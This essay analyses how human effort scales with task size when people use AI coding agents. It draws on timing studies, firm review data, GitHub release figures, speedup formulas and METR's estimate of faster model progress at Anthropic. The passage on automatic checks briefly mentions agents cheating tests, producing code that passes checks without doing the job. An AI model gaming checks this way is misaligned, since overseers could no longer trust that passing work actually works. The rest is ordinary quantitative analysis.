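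The transcripts cover larger tasks, but plotting human time against estimated task size would make the exponent look too low, because ten-minute windows can overstate the time spent on short tasks. Suppose a ten-minute task takes two minutes of attention and a 100-minute task takes 20, so the true exponent is 1. If the person is using only one session, the first task counts as at least ten minutes. If it counts as ten and the second counts as 20, the apparent exponent is 0.3.

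Random errors in the judge's estimates would also lower the measured exponent. Its estimates correlated with people's at 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. If the human estimates were correct, this much error alone would make a true exponent of 1 look like about 0.7.

### Studies from 2026 that come close

*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) keeps the agent fixed and times people on tasks of different difficulty. Ten experienced developers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to build parts of a tournament management website. One task was a simple operation in the interface, and another involved connecting a form to existing server code. Timing started after the developer had read the instructions, so it excludes reading time, and ended when all the required tests passed. Everyone used AI, and nobody measured how long the tasks would take without it, so the times can't be compared with task size. Later tasks also benefited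 from practice on earlier ones.

*SWE-chat* has far more data, almost 18,000 recorded sessions. When the agent wrote nearly all the code, a session took a median of 10.7 minutes per 100 lines added to the project, compared with 5.5 minutes when the person and the agent both wrote some of it. These figures include the agent's running time and leave out anything the person did before or after the session. They also don't show whether the minutes per line rise or fall in larger sessions, though this could be calculated from the same records.

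Other studies report only one of the two quantities. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate the engineering effort behind about 7,500 pull requests for OpenAI's Codex. These estimates measure task size, not the time people spent using AI. Output counts, such as the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic discussed by Kwa (2026), don't measure human time per task either.

*The AI Era's Lines of Code* (2026) asked engineers how many hours agents had saved or lost them in the past week, and what had made them lose time. Of 67 useful answers to the second question, 49% mentioned wrong or poor output, 21% prompting and steering, and 18% checking. These percentages measure how many people mentioned each problem, not how much time it took. The question about hours excluded time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material.

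### An experiment that would measure the exponent

The recordings that Thomas Kwa calls for would make it possible to calculate the speedup on a task of X hours done with an AI whose time horizon is Y hours. If people read all the code and redo failed work by hand, it is:

speedup = X / (prompting + waiting + checking + share of failures × X)

For example, an eight-hour task might take 20 minutes of prompting, 40 minutes of waiting and an hour of checking, with a 10% chance that the person has to redo everything. The expected total is 2.8 hours, a speedup of 2.9. If the person can do other useful work while waiting, the speedup is 3.8.

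The time horizon affects the share of attempts that fail, which limits the speedup. On a task as long as the horizon, half the attempts fail, so redoing them by hand limits the speedup to a factor of 2 even if everything else takes no time. On a task a tenth as long, Hamilton's curve for agents gives a failure rate of 16%, which raises the limit to about 6. In practice people repair most failed attempts instead of starting again, and the experiment would have to measure how long those repairs take.

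No published study seems to have collected this data, but the design is fairly simple. Researchers could take 48 tasks, 12 each of 1, 4, 16 and 64 hours. Each should be a single coherent piece of work, and the larger ones should be about as unfamiliar to the agent as the smaller ones. Different people would do the tasks with the same agent while software recorded their screens. They would continue until independent reviewers accepted the result, so that inadequate checking couldn't make larger tasks appear to take less effort. The researchers would separately log the time spent on specifying, dividing up the work, checking and correcting, along with waiting time and whether the person used it for something else.

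They could then fit an exponent to each part of human effort as well as to the total. Repeating the experiment with a second agent would show how effort depends on the time horizon, for instance with the formula

H = c × X^a / Y^b

where a is the scaling exponent and b measures how much a longer horizon helps. If b is 0.5, an agent with four times the horizon halves human effort on the same task.

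A wide range of task sizes matters more than a large number of tasks. If the human time for tasks of the same size typically varies by a factor of two, 48 tasks between 1 and 64 hours would determine the exponent to within about ±0.13, compared with ±0.35 for 48 tasks between half an hour and two hours.

The blog post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes timing people as they use current agents on tasks whose length without AI is known, such as writing a simple JavaScript interpreter, which would have taken 80 hours. It estimates that 50 tasks taking an hour each with AI would cost about $10,000, or $200 an hour. If people with AI need a tenth of the original time, the 48 tasks would take about 100 hours and cost roughly $20,000 at that rate. Timing the same tasks without AI would take another 1,020 hours and cost about ten times as much.

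It is also getting harder to find people to do the tasks without AI. *cyborg evals* argues that engineers who are used to AI have become slower without it, citing a task that took eight hours in 2024 and now takes 20. If everyone slowed down by the same factor on every task, only the coefficient would change, but people may have lost more of their skill at managing large projects than at making small fixes. The post also mentions Paul Biggar, who built a compiler in one to two weeks with Claude Code and says it would have taken him at least two years alone. That would be an effort ratio of 2% or less, but the two years is his own estimate.

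Researchers could avoid new measurements by using tasks on which people were timed before they depended on AI, such as METR's older ones. However, current agents can do many of those tasks alone, which leaves little human effort to measure. The average task in METR's first trial was about as long as the 110-minute time horizon of o3, a model from the same period. The equivalent for today's agents would be a task of about a week, and people have been timed on very few tasks that long.

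## What happens to review across whole firms

Firms' own records cover both the developer who writes the code and the colleagues who later review it, while timing one developer at work leaves out the reviewers. The records also include tasks far longer than those in the trials, and they show how much of the extra code turns into finished software.

The Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, use such records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks what engineering teams do. They combine staff data, code changes, calendars, records of AI use, and issues from project trackers such as Jira, where each issue describes a piece of work. A team marks an issue as resolved once the code is in use, so resolved issues are a measure of finished work.

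### How the estimates changed

Firms adopted agents at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and trials take longer at some firms. Chen and Stratton compare changes at firms that had adopted agents with changes over the same months at firms that hadn't yet. If weekly pull requests rose from 100 to 140 at the adopters and from 100 to 110 at the others, Chen and Stratton would attribute 30 of the adopters' 40 extra pull requests to agents. This method works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without agents. That assumption would fail if a firm bought agents because it was about to launch a big product.

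The paper changed considerably during 2026. The August version found about 30% more code but no significant rise in resolved issues. The issues had not become larger either, judging by a machine-learning model's predictions of how long each would take an engineer. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarizes the 14 November version, which adds five months of data. The August review figures in the table come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article.

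| After a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the data | 718 | 655 |
| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | not significant, at most +12% | +13.7%, borderline |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The new estimate of the gain in resolved issues is higher than the August version's upper bound. October headlines such as Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) are therefore out of date. Finished work probably did increase, but only by about a third as much as lines of code.

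Agents became much more common in the added months. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that agents started 17% of pull requests on GitHub in March and more than 40% in September. The agents also improved, but the set of firms changed between the versions too, so the difference between the two columns isn't a clean measure of progress.

The estimates also average over everyone at a firm, including engineers who don't use the agents. If half the engineers used them and the others worked as before, 44% more code across the firm would mean 88% more among the users.

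### Waiting for a reviewer

Review time in these data runs from submission to approval, so most of it may be waiting. Woodruff reports that changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer and that active review took 58.5% longer. The total rose by slightly less than either part, so the three estimates can't cover exactly the same changes.

Even a modest rise in reviewers' work can make the wait much longer. Suppose a reviewer needs 48 minutes for an average change and can therefore handle ten in an eight-hour day. Changes arrive at random, and some take longer to review than others. A standard queueing formula then gives these averages:

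| Changes per day | Hours of review per day | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.8 | 1.2 hours |
| 8 | 6.4 | 3.2 hours |
| 9 | 7.2 | 7.2 hours |

Going from six changes a day to eight adds a third to the reviewer's work but makes the wait 2.7 times as long. The wait grows so fast because a busy reviewer has little spare time to clear a backlog. In Chen and Stratton's data, the wait rose much less for a given rise in pull requests, probably in part because firms had more people review code. Pipeline Mag, citing the August version, reports that the share of workers who reviewed code rose by 14%.

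Firms can't just hand waiting changes to whoever is free. According to Woodruff, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews. If two reviewers each receive eight changes a day and can review only their own part of the program, changes wait 3.2 hours on average. If either could review any change, the average wait would be 1.4 hours with the same staff and workload.

A single approver can delay changes even when they have plenty of spare time. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton about a project where only one senior engineer could approve changes and looked at them about once a week. At that rate, a change submitted at a random moment would wait three and a half days on average.

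"Active review" can include hours when the author is revising the code and the reviewer is doing something else. If it were all reviewers' working time, 35.7% more pull requests and 58.5% more time on each would have increased review labour by 115%. Chen and Stratton estimate that review labour rose by 43.4%, so much of the longer active review was probably time between rounds of comments.

### More changes and more repairs

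Developers submitted more pull requests, but not noticeably larger ones. The August version found no significant change in pull request size. The November figures are consistent with that, since 44% more lines in 35.7% more pull requests is only about 6% more lines per request.

Other data show much larger changes. *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* quotes 2025 figures from Faros AI, another seller of engineering analytics: 98% more pull requests, a 154% increase in their size and a 91% increase in review time. If reviewers' effort rose in line with review time, it grew as pull request size to the power 0.69. But the 91% includes waiting, and review time at Chen and Stratton's firms rose by half even though code changes did not get larger, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from size. Faros's figures also vary widely. NetForemost's *The bottleneck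 didn't disappear. It just changed its address* (2026), a marketing article, quotes a Faros estimate that median review time rose by 441%.

At Chen and Stratton's firms, reviewers also sent back a larger share of the changes. In the August version, the share of pull requests for which a reviewer asked for changes rose by 12 percentage points from 13%. Together with 23% more pull requests, this means that for every 100 submitted before:

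| | Before agents | After agents, same share sent back | After agents, actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 100 | 123 | 123 |
| Sent back for changes | 13 | 16 | 31 |
| Not sent back | 87 | 107 | 92 |

Of the 18 additional repairs, 15 came from the higher share of pull requests that reviewers sent back and only 3 from the larger number of pull requests. The number of pull requests that needed no changes rose by only 6%, which helps explain why so little of the extra code became finished work.

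The obvious explanation is that agents write worse drafts than people, or that people check agents' drafts less carefully before submitting them. Reviewers may also have become stricter. The same junior engineer said the company began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages. Developers may also use agents in parts of a program they know less well, where their own drafts would have needed more changes too. At these firms, nobody has had reviewers judge drafts without knowing whether the author used an agent, which would separate the effect of worse drafts from that of stricter reviewers.

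AI review tools had taken over little of this work. By March 2026, nearly 80% of the firms had them, but the tools commented on only 10.8% of pull requests.

### Whether more bugs got through

Woodruff had expected teams faced with so much code to approve changes without really reading them. After seeing the November version, he withdrew that claim for typical firms. Review had become slower and produced more comments. Bug reports per developer hadn't risen significantly, and the estimate suggested a slight fall.

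If the number of developers stayed the same, the amount of code rose 44% while bug reports held constant, so reports per line fell 31%. Reports per resolved issue fell about 12%. Reviewers may have caught the additional mistakes before release. Agents may also have written many lines that do little and therefore rarely cause problems.

But bug reports are a rough measure of quality. Some faults appear only months later, and firms that adopted agents in mid-2026 had little time to find them. Woodruff points out that the paper has no data on outages, and that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most. Bugs rose by 9% in the Faros figures, which cover an earlier period.

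### Review labour and the amount of code

Chen and Stratton estimate that coding labour at these firms fell by 22.7% while review labour rose by 43.4%. If the total for the two stayed the same, review would have grown from about 34% of it to 49%, almost as much as coding.

How this growth compares with the growth in work depends entirely on the measure of work:

| Measure of work | Growth | Review labour per unit | Apparent exponent |
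|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 44% | unchanged | 0.99 |
| Pull requests | 35.7% | +6% | 1.18 |
| Resolved issues | 13.7% | +26% | 2.8 |

Review labour grew almost exactly in proportion to lines of code, as Liang's model would predict, but much faster than the number of finished issues. The last row mainly reflects a change in how firms produced the code. People wrote most of it before adoption, and afterwards agents wrote more of it and reviewers sent more of it back. This changed the coefficient, so the exponent of 2.8 is misleading.

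Even the figure of 0.99 is weak evidence for Liang's theory, because these firms reviewed more changes of about the same size. If the effort of reviewing a change is proportional to the square root of its length, a firm that goes from 1,000 to 1,440 changes of 70 lines each still needs 44% more review. If it kept to 1,000 changes and made each one 44% longer, it would need only 20% more. Growth in the number of changes therefore can't distinguish the two theories.

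In their data, resolved issues rose by 13.7%. If total labour stayed constant, each issue took about 12% less human time on average. That average includes engineers without agents and work done by hand, so the saving was probably larger where people used agents. The August version found no significant change in the number of engineers but couldn't rule out a fall of up to 13.8%, which would make the saving per issue considerably larger.

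### The projection to 2031

In Chen and Stratton's model, engineers either write drafts or review them, and AI changes both the speed of writing and the quality of the drafts. Review can become a bottleneck because more drafts arrive or because each draft needs more work.

A small example shows how this limits output. Each of the twelve engineers on a product team can write four drafts a week or review eight, so eight write, four review, and the team finishes 32 drafts a week. Agents then double the speed of writing, and the team moves people between the two jobs to finish as many drafts as possible.

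| Situation | Writers | Reviewers | Finished per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| Writing twice as fast, same quality | 6 | 6 | 48 |
| Writing twice as fast, each draft needs 50% more review | 4.8 | 7.2 | 38.4 |
| Writing takes no human time, each draft needs 50% more review | 0 | 12 | 64 |

With worse drafts, doubling the speed of writing raises output by only 20%. Even if agents got so fast that nobody spent any time on writing, the team would finish at most 64 changes a week. Only faster review, or drafts that need less of it, could raise that limit.

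Woodruff reports two projections from the November version. If review stays at its present pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031, or about 10% a year over five years, and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4% over the same five years, or about 35% a year.

Both cases depend on applying estimates from early agents to five more years of progress. The slow case is probably too pessimistic if agents' drafts improve, since reviewers could then approve more of them without another round. Hiring more reviewers would also raise output, but it wouldn't lower the human effort per change. The fast case requires more than quicker approvals, and a firm that tracks only the time to approval can't tell why it fell. As Woodruff notes, it falls both when better tests help people understand a change sooner and when people stop reading it.

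### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) find a similar pattern among individual developers, with much larger numbers. They combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of AI use for more than 100,000 developers. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. A release is a version of the software packaged for people to use.

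Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier. Developers who hadn't officially adopted AI by 2026 might be using it privately, so an earlier comparison group is less likely to include AI users. But anything else that changed on GitHub during that year could affect the result. Developers may also adopt a tool just as they start a new project, when they would have written more code anyway. The team matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks to reduce this problem, and ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a check.

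The effects shrink at almost every step from code to software. These are the figures for developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work unattended:

| Measure | Level after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
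| Releases | 1.3 times |

These figures come from the May 2026 version. Pipeline Mag reports that a later version, with more than 500,000 developers, puts the increase in commits at 240% instead of 180%, and the increase in projects at 80% instead of 50%. The increase in releases is still 30%.

Unlike Chen and Stratton's firms, these developers seem to have submitted larger changes. When they used agents that work alongside them, lines of code rose 8.4-fold and pull requests 1.65-fold, which works out to about five times as many lines per pull request. Some of those lines may never have been in a pull request, because people working alone often add code directly to their projects. Many public projects also have only one developer, whereas the Jellyfish data come from companies where colleagues review each other's work.

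### The weak-link explanation

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a weak-link model. Each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and an abundance of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions. A blog post with the same title as the paper, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), adds that about 75% of a gain at one stage passes to the next. In the usual formula for such models, these numbers give

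output = (0.75 × input^(−3) + 0.25 × effort^(−3))^(−1/3)

where input is what the previous stage produces and everything is relative to its level before AI. If human effort doesn't change, the limits are strict:

| Input from the previous stage | Output of this stage |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.07 times |
| 2 times | 1.43 times |
| 10 times | 1.59 times |
| Unlimited | 1.59 times |

Most of a small gain carries over to later stages, but a very large gain is almost entirely lost. Autocomplete raised lines of code 3.3-fold. Applying the formula five times, once for each later measure in the previous table, gives 9% more releases, close to the 10% that the team measured. This match isn't an independent test, because the researchers chose the model's numbers to fit these data. Even an unlimited number of lines would increase releases by barely more than 9%. The larger gains from agents require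 AI to help at later stages too, for instance by preparing whole pull requests.

The formula also assumes that human effort must grow in proportion to output, so it can't be used to test whether this is true. If both the input and human effort double, output doubles, and even with unlimited input, doubling output always requires doubling effort. Liang's model makes the same assumption. The data determine only how strongly a shortage of human effort limits output.

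Nobody measured human effort at each stage, either, and releases might grow less than code for other reasons. Agents may use more lines for the same feature. Developers may abandon more experiments when trying something out takes an hour instead of a week. A team that publishes a new version every month may also put three times as many features into each one, so its work would grow while the number of releases stayed the same.

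Users could also be a bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found more new apps but no rise in total use during the apps' first three months. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have had time to discover them. Neither explanation involves the time code review takes. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which may have users from its first day.

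### Measures of delivery

Surveys and other telemetry mostly find that faster coding hasn't sped up delivery to the same degree. DORA, Google's research programme on software teams, popularized measures such as how often a team releases changes, how long a change takes to reach users and how often one causes a failure. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports no measurable improvement in these measures across whole organizations, despite gains for individuals. *‘Speeding up coding alone won’t translate into business outcomes’* (Harris, 2026) describes an October survey by Atlassian, the company behind Jira, in which developers still reported mixed gains and growing frustration with AI coding tools.

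Part of the reason is that most of the work isn't coding. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* puts writing and testing code at roughly 25% to 35% of software development, with the rest going to review, working out requirements, debugging, meetings and documentation. If agents took over all the writing and testing and nothing else changed, a team would get only 33% to 54% more done. Chen and Stratton's 13.7% is well below that limit. Current agents also debug and write documentation, so their limit should be higher.

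Some teams do much better than average. *The bottleneck AI coding assistants moved rather than removed* cites a DORA finding that around 40% of teams combine frequent delivery with few failures, and attributes this to the capacity to check code that they built up before adopting AI. These teams may also have simpler products or more experienced engineers. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare similar teams that automate different amounts of their checking, and record the hours people spend on each finished piece of work.

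## What the scaling implies for gains from better agents

However fast an agent works, the people using it can't get through tasks faster than their own share of the work allows. Suppose a task of E hours needs a fixed f hours of human effort, plus c hours for each hour of its size. Then H = f + cE, and the speedup is

speedup = E / (f + cE) = 1 / (c + f/E)

As tasks get larger, f/E shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches its upper limit of 1/c. For the team in the earlier example, which spends half an hour per task plus a tenth of the task's size, that limit is 10.

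| Human effort in hours | 1-hour task | 10-hour task | 100-hour task | 1,000-hour task | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 + 0.1E | 1.7 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 9.95 | 10 |
| 0.25 + 0.1E | 2.9 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 9.98 | 10 |
| 0.5 + 0.05E | 1.8 | 10 | 18 | 19.8 | 20 |
| 0.6 × √E | 1.7 | 5.3 | 17 | 53 | none |

Halving the fixed half hour helps a lot on one-hour tasks and hardly at all on long ones, while halving c does the opposite. When the exponent is below 1, as in the last row, the speedup keeps rising with task size even if the agent never improves. But this only benefits people whose tasks grow, so a team that always gives its agent ten-hour tasks would stay at a speedup of 5.3.

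Better agents can still bring very large gains when human effort is proportional to task size. Liang points out that cutting c from 1 to 0.1 makes people ten times as productive, and the model sets no lower limit on c. If c halved every year from 0.1, a 100-hour task would take 49 minutes of human effort after five years, a speedup of 123 times. Thirty of those minutes would be the fixed briefing time, so shortening the briefing would then help more than another improvement in c.

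Figures from OpenAI suggest c is falling quickly in its own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of research tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The last two columns convert these shares into interventions per task, assuming agents need help at random and equally often in all tasks of the same size.

| Estimated time for a person | Completed without intervention, March | October | Implied interventions per task, March | October |
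|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Over seven months, the implied number of interventions roughly halved for both task sizes. At both the start and end of that period, tasks twice as long needed about 1.4 times as many interventions, which gives an apparent exponent of just under 0.5. Liang expects better agents to lower the coefficient without changing the exponent. These figures fit that pattern, except that the exponent should have been 1.

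This is weak evidence against proportional effort, though, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks also makes the exponent look too low. OpenAI's tasks were mixed, with estimated success ranging from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The figures also don't include how long each intervention took.

### Reading, trusting or testing the code

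Thomas Kwa's speedup equation, which the previous sections used for code that people read in full, has three versions that differ in how people deal with the agent's mistakes. In each, t is the time the task takes by hand and p is the share of the agent's work that the person rejects and redoes by hand.

- **Every line read:** speedup = t / (prompting + generation + checking + p × t)
- **Accepted unread:** speedup = t / (prompting + generation + added risk of a bug × cost of a bug + p × t)
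- **Checked automatically:** speedup = t / (prompting + generation + risk of a false pass × cost of a bug + p × t)

A person who reads every line keeps working on the code until it is as reliable as their own. Someone who accepts code unread saves that time but sometimes has to deal with a bug, and the resulting loss can exceed t if it includes lost revenue or delays to other projects. With automatic checks, the remaining risk is that the agent's code passes them without doing the job.

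The table is for a task that would take 240 minutes by hand, starting with an agent whose work takes 40 minutes to check and whose user rejects 20% of it. A better agent cuts checking to 10 minutes and rejections to 5%. The last two rows use invented figures for the other cases: a bug adds eight hours of work, leaving code unread adds a 5% risk of a bug, and 1% of automatically checked results pass when they shouldn't.

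| Case | Prompting | Generation | Checking or expected cost of bugs | Redoing rejected work | Total minutes | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every line read | 10 | 10 | 40 | 48 | 108 | 2.2 |
| Every line read, better agent | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 42 | 5.7 |
| Accepted unread, better agent | 10 | 10 | 24 | 12 | 56 | 4.3 |
| Checked automatically | 5 | 5 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 17.2 | 14 |

More than half of the better agent's improvement comes from fewer rejections. Even generating code instantly would have raised the original speedup only from 2.2 to 2.4.

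In this example, accepting the better agent's work unread makes the person slower, because it saves 10 minutes of checking but adds an expected 24 minutes of dealing with problems. It would save time overall only if the added risk were below about 2%, compared with about 8% when checking took 40 minutes. A better agent's code can therefore still be worth reading, because it may also be quicker to read.

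Automatic checks save time by giving the agent some of the information a person would otherwise put in the prompt, and by letting several agents attempt the task at once. Kwa expected speedups of more than five times on whole projects only if AI wrote better code than people, if checks took little effort and agents rarely cheated them, or if prompting and code generation became much faster.

How the speedup changes with task size depends on which parts of the equation grow with t. If every part grows in proportion to t, the speedups for the two agents whose code people read stay at 2.2 and 5.7. If only the rejected work grows, they rise towards limits of 1/p, which are 5 and 20. But agents fail more often on longer tasks, so p probably rises with t, which could make the speedup fall.

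### Running several agents at once

Kwa's equation includes the time people wait for the agent. Someone who does other useful work during those ten minutes, often supervising a second agent, gets a speedup of 7.5 from the better agent instead of 5.7.

Suppose each task is worth four hours of work by hand. It takes 30 minutes of attention and the agent needs another 90 minutes by itself. If the agents never need attention at the same moment, one person can finish:

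| Agents running | Tasks per hour | Hours' worth of work per hour | Attention per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 30 minutes |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 30 minutes |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 30 minutes |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 30 minutes |

With four agents the person is always busy, and any more agents would sit idle until the person was free. Output per hour has quadrupled, but only because the person no longer waits for agents. The effort ratio is 0.125 in every row, and its inverse, 8, is the largest speedup that concurrency can achieve. In practice the limit is lower because switching between tasks takes effort. If keeping track of four agents adds ten minutes to each task, the person finishes 1.5 tasks per hour instead of two.

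*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's records to measure how many people run several Codex agents at once. In the week before 11 June 2026, about two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran more than one agent at a time. Inside the company, only 10.7% of users never did, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point. OpenAI's staff know the tools unusually well and have no usage limits.

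Even there, heavy use is concentrated in a small group. The median employee had agents running for a total of 2.5 hours on 11 June, while someone at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day. A person who spent eight hours only supervising that work could give each hour of agent time less than seven minutes. This figure can't be converted into an effort ratio, because nobody knows how much the agents produced in those 71 hours.

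### Larger requests and less valuable ones

People also respond to better agents by giving them more to do at once. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request from a 0.1% sample of individual users who allowed OpenAI to train on their data.

| Users who sent at least one request of this size | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An hour or more | 35.4% | 70.2% |
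| Eight hours or more | 2.1% | 25.6% |

These shares would rise even if requests stayed the same size, because someone who sends more requests is more likely to send a large one. But if users were otherwise alike, they would have to send about 2.8 times as many requests to explain the first row and about 14 times as many to explain the second. No single increase fits both, so requests almost certainly did get larger. The data don't show whether the agents completed them successfully.

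The fixed part of human effort gives people a reason to delegate one large task instead of several small ones. If a task of E hours takes H = 0.5 + 0.1E hours of human attention, ten separate one-hour tasks take six hours of attention, while a single ten-hour task takes an hour and a half. Users can also reduce the fixed part by saving instructions for reuse, as with skills in Codex. The share of active Codex users who used a skill rose from 5.4% in March to 26.6% in June.

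In long sessions, the largest request tends to come first, followed by narrower refinements. The opening message was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for over an hour's work. Measuring human effort by the opening message alone would therefore miss much of the effort spent on correction.

Other people use their agents for work that wasn't worth doing before. For example, a chart might save a researcher 30 minutes but take three hours to program, so nobody would make it without AI. At an effort ratio of 0.1, it takes 18 minutes, and the researcher gains only 12 minutes even though the task was sped up tenfold. Kwa lists examples from METR, such as building a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Work of this kind also inflated the savings factors in METR's transcript study.

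### Smaller teams

Most large projects involve several people, who also need time to coordinate with each other. Liang models the time a team of n people needs to finish a project as

T = cE/n + βn + γτn

More people divide the work, which shrinks the first term. The second is the effort of keeping everyone's intentions consistent. The third is the effort of fitting together what they produce, which grows with τ, the amount of output per person. The team size that finishes soonest is

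n* = √(cE / (β + γτ))

Liang calculates it for a project of 5,000 units, with β fixed at 0.5:

| Agents | c | Output per person (τ) | Best team size | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 0.5 | 2 | 60 | 84 |
| Strong | 0.2 | 5 | 32 | 63 |
| Frontier | 0.1 | 10 | 18 | 55 |

The frontier team needs a tenth of the labour, since 18.3 people working for 54.8 units of time is about 1,000 units of labour instead of 10,000. But it finishes less than twice as fast, so better agents mostly reduce the number of people needed.

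On a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of the reduction in team size comes from there being less human work to share. The rest comes from Liang's assumption that each person's larger output makes more work for everyone else. If agents combined everyone's output and so removed this extra work, the best team with frontier agents would have 32 people and finish in 32 units of time. Firms may take on bigger projects instead of shrinking their teams. With frontier agents and a project ten times as large, the best team size is 58.

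The model also shows why calendar time is a poor guide to human effort. At the best team size, a project four times as large takes only twice as long, because it has twice as many people. Calendar time therefore grows with project size with an exponent of 0.5, even though the human effort has grown fourfold.

### From eight times the code to 2.5 times the research

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa tried to work out how much more research this represents. The simplest version treats research output as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and running experiments:

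output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code rises by a factor of M and the other work doesn't change, research output rises by a factor of M^β. Kwa sets β at one half, so eight times the code gives √8, or 2.83, times the research. The same increase in code would give 1.9 times the research if β were 30%, and 4.3 times if it were 70%.

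The answer depends much less on how easily code can substitute for other work. The formula above assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, and Kwa also tries other values.

| Elasticity | Speed of coding, relative to before AI | Share of time now spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

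If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers spend less time coding and have a lot left for the rest, so they must code extremely fast to produce eight times as much code. If code is a good substitute for the other work, they spend most of their time coding, so a smaller gain in speed is enough to produce the same amount. Either way, research output nearly triples.

Much of the argument assumes that people use their time well, and in particular that researchers wouldn't write eight times as much code unless it was useful. The same formula gives mixed results elsewhere. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, 44% more code would imply 20% more output, and resolved issues rose by 13.7%. The developers Demirer and colleagues studied wrote 17.3 times as much code, which would imply more than four times the output, but they published only 1.3 times as many releases.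 Neither resolved issues nor releases measure value well, but the large gap in the second study suggests that extra code can be worth far less than the formula implies.

Kwa adjusts for some of this. AI probably helps less with high-stakes code, which people have to check more carefully. If half of coding time used to go into such code, the eightfold total could consist of routine code written 23 times as fast and high-stakes code written 2.8 times as fast. Research output would then rise 2.5-fold, and other plausible mixtures give 2.3 to 2.7.

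Agents may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise in code per person by a middle value of 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much real code and about twice the research. Kwa thinks the true bloat factor is probably no more than about two, because AI was already writing most of the code when code per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times its old level. Kwa isn't confident of anything stronger, since code could become more bloated once researchers no longer have time to read it.

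Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but it could be too low because it assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as productive, a figure of 2.83 would become 3.2. Other METR researchers disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

The speed at which a company's models improve is a more direct measure of the gain. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast wouldn't surprise them. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

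The main published measurement, which combines scores on many benchmarks, rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. Lorica adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to messier work.

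Researchers must have become more than twice as productive, because progress depends on more than their labour. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the size of the gain. Models improve through more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times (2² to 3²) as productive.

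Cotra thinks the current figure may be nearer ten, since each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve, but developers have misjudged their own speedups before. Cotra neither worked on METR's assessment nor saw the unredacted version. A formula from Ryan Greenblatt that Kwa uses gives a lower answer:

speed of progress = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

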